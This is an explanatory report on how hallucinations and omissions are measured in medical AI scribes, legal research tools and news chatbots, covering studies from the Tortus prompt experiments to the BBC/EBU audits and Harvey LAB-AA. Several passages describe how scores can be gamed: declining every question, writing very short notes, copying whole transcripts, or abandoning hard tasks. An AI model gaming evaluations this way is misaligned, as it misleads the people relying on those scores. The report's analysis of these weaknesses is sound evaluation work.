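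| Revising a prompt for notes with fixed fields (Experiment 6 to 11) | 4 → 3 (major and minor) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

GPT-4's prompt in Experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. Experiment 8 replaced that warning with rules a doctor could check. The note had to state whether the patient had drug allergies, include important negative findings such as the absence of fever, and list each medicine with its dose and frequency. If the transcript didn't establish a problem's status, the model had to write "unknown".

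Major omissions fell by more than half. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, but this is much weaker evidence of improvement, because if the two prompts were equally good, five errors would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The team aimed to change one thing at a time, but here it also changed the note's template, so the specific rules may not account for all of the improvement.

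In one test, GPT-4 broke the transcript into short separate facts and then wrote the note from those. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, probably partly because the facts lost their context and any mistake in the list passed into the note. The team rejected the change. This result is the study's best evidence that testing matters, because extracting facts first seems sensible and a team relying on intuition could easily have released this version. A later template-driven method also produced more major hallucinations and minor omissions than Experiment 8.

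The notes with fixed fields were for electronic record systems. Over three revisions, the team added style rules, told GPT-4 to focus on the patient's main clinical problems, and limited the headings it could use. After these changes, the notes no longer had major omissions. However, the team revised the prompts after seeing errors in the same consultations, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

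Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts make fewer errors than doctors do. They base this on an earlier study, which found one error and four omissions per human-written note. The model's notes in Experiment 11 had about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions each, but different people graded the two sets of notes. Notes written by the team's own clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so the model was not clearly better.

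### Why omissions have to count

A note that reads only "Patient has a cough" contains no hallucinations if the patient has a cough. A team that scored notes only on invented details would favour prompts that produced very short notes, much as a chatbot can get a low hallucination rate by declining every question. Scoring omissions as well prevents this. But an AI scribe could then score perfectly by copying the whole transcript, so the team also has to limit length or ask doctors whether the note is usable.

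Counting omissions as well as hallucinations can also change which prompt a team chooses. Experiment 8 had fewer omissions than Experiment 1, which used the team's original prompt, but slightly more hallucinations, most of which were minor. A team that counted only hallucinations would have kept the original prompt.

Leaving out a single word can also create a false statement. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The AI scribe omitted "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.

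Omissions are also harder to detect automatically. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, altered notes by adding, changing or removing one fact, then tested whether LLM judges rated the flawed version below the original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fact was added or changed, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was removed. A team tuning its prompts with such a judge could reduce invented facts without noticing that its notes omit more.

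The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Listing facts first had made GPT-4 a worse writer, but it gives a judge something definite to look for. Even so, the method misses most omissions, so doctors still have to look for them. (Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells evaluation software.)

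### Weighting errors by harm

If all errors are weighted equally, a wrong clinic name affects the score as much as a wrong insulin dose. A prompt that removes ten trivial mistakes but adds a dangerous one then looks like an improvement. The simplest remedy is to divide errors into major and minor. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a finer scale for chatbots' medical advice to patients.

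The method searches each response for phrases that could lead to harm if the patient acted on them, and gives each phrase a weight. An instruction to avoid a doctor gets 4 points, a numerical dose or a mention of the emergency room gets 3, naming warfarin or insulin gets 2.5, and "stop" gets 1.2. The score for a response *x* is

score = (sum of the weights of the phrases found)/(1 + log(1 + |*x*|))

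where |*x*| is the number of tokens. Dividing by a slowly growing function of length keeps long answers from scoring high only because they are long. A separate measure estimates how closely the response relates to the question.

Doshi tested three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small, older models, on 200 artificial patient questions. The largest gave a treatment instruction in 31% of its responses and an urgent warning in 34%. The smallest gave treatment instructions in 14% and almost no urgent warnings, but told patients not to do something in 28%. A count of factual errors would not reveal these differences. Risk scores rose substantially when questions invited advice on treatment, so the results also depend on the choice of questions. A fourth model, Phi-3-mini, had an average risk score of 0.36, but the riskiest tenth of its responses scored 0.98 or more.

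The serious weakness is that the score doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. In one test question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait it out at home. The answer "Go to the emergency room immediately" scores 4.5 risk points before the adjustment for length, while "Yes, you can wait this out at home" scores zero, though it could be fatal. Doshi acknowledges that the score doesn't measure correctness and isn't meant for deciding whether to release a product. Training a model to lower the score would discourage urgent warnings. A safer approach is to have a clinician decide which statements are wrong, then weight those errors by the harm they could do.

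In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis rated each error in a commercial AI scribe's notes from 0 to 5 for potential harm. An echocardiogram recorded in place of an electrocardiogram rated 2, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes rated 4. Each note started with 4 points and lost 0.2 for every point of severity in each of four categories: hallucinations, omissions, misplaced information and bias.

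Even this score can obscure a serious error. A note with a single error of the highest severity and no other faults still gets 3 out of 4, the same as a note with three mild errors rated 2, 2 and 1. Nineteen notes contained a serious error, rated 4 or 5, but only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the nineteen scored 3 or more. For a hospital, the share of notes with any serious error is more useful than the average score.

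### Error rates in routine care

The Davis pilot is one of the few studies to report error rates from real appointments. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts, omissions in 18% and a serious error of some kind in 5.3%. The study came from the health system using the scribe, but the vendor supplied the data on editing.

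Some of Asgari and colleagues' findings also held in the Davis study. Omissions were again more common than hallucinations, and hallucinations were again more likely to be serious (22%, compared with 11% of omissions). The two studies' error rates are hard to compare. If errors were spread at random, Asgari and colleagues' hallucination rate of 1.5% of sentences would put a hallucination in about 35% of notes, three times the Davis figure. But the Davis doctors judged the notes of their own appointments, usually hours later, and counted an omission only if they would have included the information themselves. They were also volunteers and early adopters. The Davis study did not test the prompts that did best in the Tortus study.

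*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, though with simulated consultations. Three unnamed commercial scribes were run on 142 consultations, including all 57 in PriMock. An AI panel looked for errors and tried to refute each one. At least one error remained in 31% of all notes and 43% of the PriMock notes. In Asgari and colleagues' Experiment 11, at most 12% of notes could have contained a hallucination, and none had a major omission. The difference may come from the products or the grading. Two of the three scribes also worked from audio, so they could mishear a drug name, whereas GPT-4 was given a written transcript.

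Grading instructions alone can greatly change the measured error rate. Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same suspected errors from 115 notes under two sets of instructions. It confirmed errors in 28% of the notes when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and in 97% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Clinicians who checked small samples accepted nearly all the errors the strict panel had confirmed, but also all 13 of the rejected errors they saw. The 31% is therefore probably too low by a doctor's standard.

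Other reports of error rates point in different directions:

| Study | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues (2025) | People with ties to the scribe's vendor | Hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes |
| Bergman and colleagues (2026) | The scribe's vendor | Errors in 24% of the scribe's notes according to an automated reviewer, and 6% according to clinicians |
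| Grolleau and colleagues (2026) | Researchers testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model | Hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries, omissions in 25 |

Fox and colleagues describe the two vendor studies, and the third study appears in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on AI medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches Asgari and colleagues' figure.

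Larger studies often measure something other than the error rate per note. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial of two scribes that eased some signs of burnout but produced clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial collected reports of errors by survey, so it gives no error rate per note. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standardized cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the AI scribes' notes scored lower, which casts some doubt on Asgari and colleagues' claim to have beaten human note-takers. The human group included pharmacists and nurses as well as doctors (UW Medicine, 2026).

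All these rates describe the scribe's draft before a doctor corrected it. Doctors at Davis changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unchanged. An unchanged note may have been accurate, or the doctor may not have read it carefully. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors, points out that published studies don't show whether clinicians catch the errors. In England, where 27 different scribes are in use, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that patients are often the ones who notice them, Stanciuc reports.

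## Testing legal research tools

A legal research tool answers a question about the law and cites the cases and statutes behind its answer. Unlike an AI scribe, which works from a single consultation, it first has to find the right sources in a very large database. In 2023 and 2024, several companies advertised this retrieval step as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. The team, from Stanford and Yale, released its first results in May 2024, so its error rates describe products now more than two years old, but its definition of hallucination is less dated.

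### Real cases that don't support the answer

The companies meant different things by "hallucination". One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns LexisNexis's rival Westlaw, apparently used the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis promised only that its links led to real documents. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool could meet that standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation.

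The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They call the second fault misgrounding. If someone asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, "yes" is accurate if the tool cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination, even though the answer is true. A refusal or a "yes" with no citation is incomplete.

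A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but to catch a real case cited for something it doesn't support, the lawyer has to read it and know whether later courts overruled it. In one answer, LexisNexis's tool presented an overturned California ruling as current law and cited the case that overturned it as support. In another, Westlaw's tool attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of what it had decided.

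Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and suppresses any that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If they are right, the software removes the citation that would expose the error but leaves the false statement in the answer. An eval that checked only the citations would score this as an improvement.

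### 202 questions, three products

The team wrote or adapted 162 of its 202 questions and copied the other 40 from existing question sets. It registered them publicly before the test, so it couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 rested on a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

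The researchers pasted each question into each product by hand and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, using only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and gave 85% of them the same grade. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Accurate minus hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
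| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 48 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 9 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 3 |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches practice guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers rather than cases.

Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. By that rough estimate, length accounts for a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

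All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did when it answered from memory, which suggests that retrieval helps. But GPT-4 answered more questions than the two Thomson Reuters products, and when those products did answer, they weren't significantly more trustworthy. The comparison also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

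The researchers identified the likely causes of hallucinations by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant documents but misread them, and a better search engine would do little to prevent these reasoning errors.

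### The vendors' objections

The May 2024 preprint covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product, since Ask Practical Law AI wasn't intended for research into case law. Stanford replied that the company had refused several requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

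After the updated results, Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters raised a better objection, that the questions included types customers rarely or never ask. In its own tests, the company used hundreds of real research questions, had two lawyers grade each answer and a third settle disagreements, and found about 90% accuracy.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. Only the vendors know what customers ask. The team chose demanding questions to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as the advertising implied, and the choice was reasonable for that purpose. But a law firm deciding whether to buy Westlaw's tool needs the error rate on questions like its own. Dahn's 90% would be more useful for this if his post defined accuracy, because a right answer with the wrong case attached might have counted as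 accurate.

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate and that a new version, released in late April 2024, had addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April, so their results don't cover that version. The company still used the study to advertise its lead over Thomson Reuters, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

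### What newer evaluations measure

In 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still said that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate 17–33% of the time. That range comes from one test of three products in the spring of 2024 and is now dated. Most newer evaluations measure something else.

In 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI compared five legal AI tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, performed best. HalluHard uses legal questions to test whether citations support claims, but it tests general models, not Westlaw or Lexis.

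Harvey's *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* reports hallucination rates of 0.2% for the company's own assistant, 0.7% for Claude, 1.3% for ChatGPT and 1.9% for Gemini. These rates are far lower than the Stanford figures, but they are shares of sentences, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers. If hallucinations were spread randomly across sentences, a 20-sentence answer would contain at least one about 4% of the time at Harvey's rate and 32% of the time at Gemini's.

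In May 2026, Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in which a model reads a folder of documents and drafts the kind of work a junior lawyer might. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) gives the example of a $458 million acquisition. The model has to find which clauses in eight major contracts a change of ownership would trigger, then write a memo for the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. Models work without internet access, so LAB tests faithfulness to a client's documents more than knowledge of the law.

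### A veto for invented facts

Suppose a memo meets 19 of the 20 criteria in its rubric and cites a court case that doesn't exist. If the score is the average over the criteria, the memo gets 95%. If any invention cancels all credit, it gets zero. A judge may fine the lawyer who files that memo, so 95% badly overstates what it is worth unchecked. (Weighting errors by harm, as some medical evals do, falls between the two rules.)

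Harvey LAB-AA, a version of LAB run by Artificial Analysis, added a veto of this kind in version 1.1. It differs from the simple example in two ways, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes. First, LAB already required a memo to meet every criterion, so a memo that meets 19 out of 20 scores zero even if it invents nothing. Second, the hallucination check compares the memo only with the documents supplied for the task, not with case law or statutes, so an invented contract clause triggers the veto but an invented court case doesn't.

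| Memo | Average over criteria | Every criterion required | Every criterion required, plus LAB-AA's veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 19 of 20, invents nothing | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Meets 20 of 20, invents nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meets 20 of 20, invents a contract clause | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Meets 20 of 20, invents a court case | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The check uses two LLM judges. The first lists statements that seem to contradict the documents or have no basis in them. The second re-examines each statement, tries to dismiss it, and grades the remaining ones as material or minor. Only material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a substantive point, trigger the veto. Three other judges grade the memo against the rubric, and the task's score is the share of them that find it meets every criterion.

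The rubric also stops a model from getting past the veto simply by writing very little.

### What the veto costs

The score depends heavily on which errors count as "material". A memo that invents a notice period in a contract has clearly misled the client. Whether a wrong date for a board meeting matters depends on what the client is trying to decide, and two lawyers could reasonably disagree. Their disagreement would move an average slightly, but under the veto it decides whether the memo gets full marks or none. Each legal practice area has only five tasks, so one disputed finding can move a model's score in that area by 20 points.

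The rule also hides progress, because a developer who cuts a model's material hallucinations from five per memo to one will see no change in the headline score. Requiring a model to meet every criterion has a similar effect. The rubrics have a median of 55 criteria, and a model with an independent 94% chance of meeting each would meet all 55 only about 3% of the time.

Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes the share of criteria met, the number of hallucinations per task, and a score that allows one or two missed criteria. Hallucinations per task is the most useful measure for a team working on false statements, but it excludes tasks the model abandoned, so a model that gave up on the hardest tasks could look more truthful.

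### How scores moved

Artificial Analysis doesn't report the all-criteria score without the veto, so its figures can't isolate the veto's effect. Comparing versions can't isolate it either, because the models, tasks and judges also changed. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led version 1.0 in July 2026 with 14.2%. By early December, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led version 1.1 with 20.8%. A veto can't raise the score of the same work, so the increase must have come from the other changes.

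Two benchmarks provide some indirect evidence. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results without a veto on Harvey's private tasks, and nine of its models also appear among the leaders in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. The table uses each model's Artificial Analysis score at maximum effort, or at the highest setting listed.

| Model | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks passed, no veto (Vals AI) | Tasks passed, with veto (Artificial Analysis) |
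|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.05 | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.06 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.09 | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen4 Max | 0.36 | 21.3% | 9.4% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 0.62 | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.74 | 18.3% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.75 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 0.89 | 23.8% | 10.0% |

The four OpenAI models, which rarely invent anything, score nearly the same with and without the veto. Four of the other five score about half as high with it, and GPT-6.2 Astra moves from behind those four to ahead of them. One would expect this pattern if the veto worked as intended, but Fable 5.2 doesn't fit it. Vals AI also warns that the two sets of results aren't comparable, since the judges and the software around the models differ.

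Another reason for caution is that Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to look for hallucinations, and OpenAI's models have by far the fewest. Artificial Analysis tested its three rubric judges for bias towards their own model families and found little, but it describes no such test for the hallucination checker. A second checker from another developer would help to show whether the first is biased.

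Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met an average of 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any leading model, but produced 1.68 material hallucinations per task, so a firm choosing by criteria met would have picked the model most likely to mislead it.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most of them involve fake citations. The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025), 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). Between June and October 2026, it grew by about five cases a day.

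AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 for such errors and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. A New York judge complained that fake opinions waste the other side's time and may damage the reputations of the judges named as their authors.

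The rising count doesn't show that AI tools are getting worse. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the count. The count also depends on how often opponents and judges check citations. Suppose that in one year lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI, 5% contain an invented citation, and courts catch a tenth of those. The database gains 50 cases. The next year lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI, only 1% contain an invented citation, and courts catch a fifth of those. The database gains 200 cases, although the error rate has fallen by four fifths.

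As Willison (2025) notes, these are cases in which somebody was caught, and Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more". A large share of those that courts miss probably involve misattributed sources, since a fake case is much easier to spot than a real one cited for something it doesn't say. UNC Law Library describes a change to court rules that covers both faults by requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

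To estimate how often filings contain either fault, researchers would have to draw a random sample and read every authority cited. Even then, they would count only the errors that remained after lawyers had checked the drafts, so they would not learn how often the tools went wrong.

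## Testing chatbots on news questions

Testing a public chatbot can give an error rate, which court records can't, and researchers can repeat the test later to see whether errors have fallen. News is a good subject because the chatbot can look up the answers and many people rely on chatbots for news. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that one in five Britons use AI to get news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

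### What the broadcasters asked

In December 2024 the BBC put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search engine. It opened its website to the four chatbots, asked them to use its articles where possible, and had journalists who were experts in each topic review the answers (Owen, 2025). The BBC published the results in February 2025 as Elliott's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. The journalists found a significant problem in 51% of the answers. Of the quotations that the chatbots attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or weren't in the article, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025).

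The BBC then repeated the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They all asked the same 30 core questions, which came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Nobody picked the questions for their difficulty. The broadcasters collected answers from the free versions of the same four chatbots in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 of them without knowing which chatbot had written which. They judged each answer on five criteria:

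- whether its facts and quotations are accurate
- whether the sources it cites support its claims
- whether it separates opinion from fact
- whether it adds a point of view that the broadcaster's article doesn't contain
- whether it gives a non-expert enough context to understand the answer.

For each criterion, the journalist recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's project team then rechecked every problem marked as significant. This should have removed unfair complaints but would have done less to find errors the journalists had missed. The description of the method doesn't include how often two journalists agreed. The grading was blind, which helps because broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences.

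### What the 45% contains

The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of some kind in 81%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
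| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

The 45% includes answers with significant sourcing problems, such as an entirely true answer that cites nothing or a true claim attached to the wrong article, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The closest figure to a rate of factual errors is 20%, the share of answers with a significant problem in either facts or quotations. The table's 20% for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, is very close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o responses in which OpenAI's own test found a major error, although the questions and definitions differ.

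Gemini did by far the worst overall because of its sourcing, but it had the fewest significant factual errors. It lost that advantage by misquoting people, with significant problems in 20% of its answers that contained a quotation. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

Many of the factual errors came from outdated information rather than invention. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

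The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have led chatbots to attach the broadcaster's name to claims it hadn't made. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked about the pope, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites also lifted the blocks during the test, so chatbots may have worse material to draw on in everyday use.

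Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots on stories from six BBC regional services, found a performance gap in Hindi that English-only testing would have missed. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, though only one of the six services publishes in English.

### From 51% to 37%

The international results can't be compared directly with the BBC's first study, but the BBC's own share of them can.

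| BBC questions only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 362 | 237 |
| Any significant problem | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |
| Answers with no direct link to a source | 25 | 1 |
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |

The overall fall of 14 points is too large to put down to chance, but chance could explain the six-point fall in accuracy problems. With samples of this size, a change at least that big would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had improved, and probably more often, because the four chatbots answered the same questions and tended to get the same ones wrong. Almost all of the six-point fall came from Gemini, which went from 46% to 25%, and from Copilot. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

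The BBC also changed the test between the rounds. It used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity the first time and free versions of all four assistants the second time. If paid versions are better, that would have hidden some of the progress. For the second round, the BBC and EBU had to settle the core questions further in advance, so fewer concerned breaking news. That would have exaggerated the progress, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

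Chatbots that decline fewer questions can give more sound answers but also more false ones. Across all the broadcasters, the chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate reply was "we don't know". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, repeatedly tested chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, while the share they answered falsely nearly doubled, to 35%. If the earlier share of false answers was about 18%, the chatbots gave roughly 14 more sound answers per hundred questions and 17 more false ones, which would lower their net score (sound answers minus false ones) by about three points.

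The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a 2026 round. In July 2026 it was still quoting the 45% figure at a United Nations event, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). That figure describes chatbots from the spring of 2025, and ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the study came out.

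### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, can keep up better by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day and recording the answers. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in autumn 2026 after ten weeks of testing. Staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against benchmark answers that Full Fact had written. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

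Full Fact scores chatbots on five qualities. Three overlap with the broadcasters' criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and doubt, and balance on civic questions. The other two are timeliness, which means the answer is current, and consistency, which means the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A chatbot could also get a question wrong one day and right the next, though Full Fact describes clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

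Daily testing alone can't explain such a change. The model may have produced a worse answer on Sunday by chance, the search tool may have fetched a different page, or the company may have updated the model overnight. Asking the question twenty times on the same day would help separate chance from the other two causes.

Consistency can also conflict with timeliness. When the government changes a benefit rate, a chatbot that repeats the old rate every day for ten weeks is more consistent but less correct than one that updates its answer. Graders therefore have to judge each answer against the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, as the broadcasters told their journalists to do.

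### Right 95% of the time

A test that asks each question once can't detect this kind of failure. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, its chance of being right ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, it would need about a 99.5% chance of being right on each try.

Now compare that chatbot with another, which always answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other five wrong.

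| Chatbot | Right in one run of 100 questions | Questions it gets right ten times running |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | about 95 | about 60 |
| Fixed errors | 95 | 95 |

A single run gives both chatbots about the same score, which is a fair estimate of how often they are wrong but doesn't show a difference that matters to users. The first chatbot can get any question wrong, but a user who asks twice will often get two different answers and notice that something is wrong. The second repeats its wrong answers, so asking again never helps. Real chatbots make both kinds of error, some that vary between runs and some that repeat.

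Rare random errors also take many runs to find. An error that occurs 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, but a 97% chance in 70 runs, which is ten weeks of daily questions.

### An exam made of easy questions

Google DeepMind published a test on 24 November 2026 that scores consistency directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in groups of four closely related questions, called families. The questions are meant to be easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

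The researchers tested 18 models. The five best got between 96% and 98% of prompts right on a single try. A stricter score gives credit for a family of related questions only if the model succeeds consistently across those questions and repeated tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Among 12 representative models, the lowest score was 18.6%, but all 12 could solve at least 98.5% of the families when a single success was enough, so nearly all of the failures were in families that the model could solve some of the time.

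The best model's score of 92.4% is a share of families, not of questions. The researchers also kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam, like OpenAI's test of conversations that users flagged, overrepresents questions that models get wrong. Rojas's conclusion that the best model still gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong is therefore too pessimistic.

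It also has little bearing on news questions, because errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers and every question has an undisputed answer that doesn't change. A news test could still borrow the scoring rule. Full Fact could report the share of questions each chatbot answered correctly on every day of the test, which would penalize both random errors and consistent ones.

### Whether the criteria changed the chatbots

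Alongside the 2025 study, the EBU and BBC released a toolkit that describes a good answer to a news question and lists the ways answers go wrong. This fairly complete specification treats an over-confident tone as a fault, but also refusing a legitimate question, so a developer couldn't satisfy it by making a chatbot decline everything.

There is little evidence that developers have used this work. The toolkit appeared after the second round of testing, so that round can't show its effect. The BBC's first report could have influenced the results, since it came out about three months before the second round. Answers without links had nearly disappeared by then, which is the sort of change the report called for. But companies had their own reasons to add links to their products, and none has publicly credited the BBC. In the foreword to the second report, the BBC's Pete Archer and the EBU's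 Jean Philip De Tender wrote that developers had not made these errors a priority. They asked companies to publish their own results regularly for each language and market.

The companies have said more about testing in general than about these criteria. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there is now broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o in ordinary conversations, but without a third round of tests from the broadcasters, nobody can check whether GPT-5 also does better on the news questions on which GPT-4o did badly.

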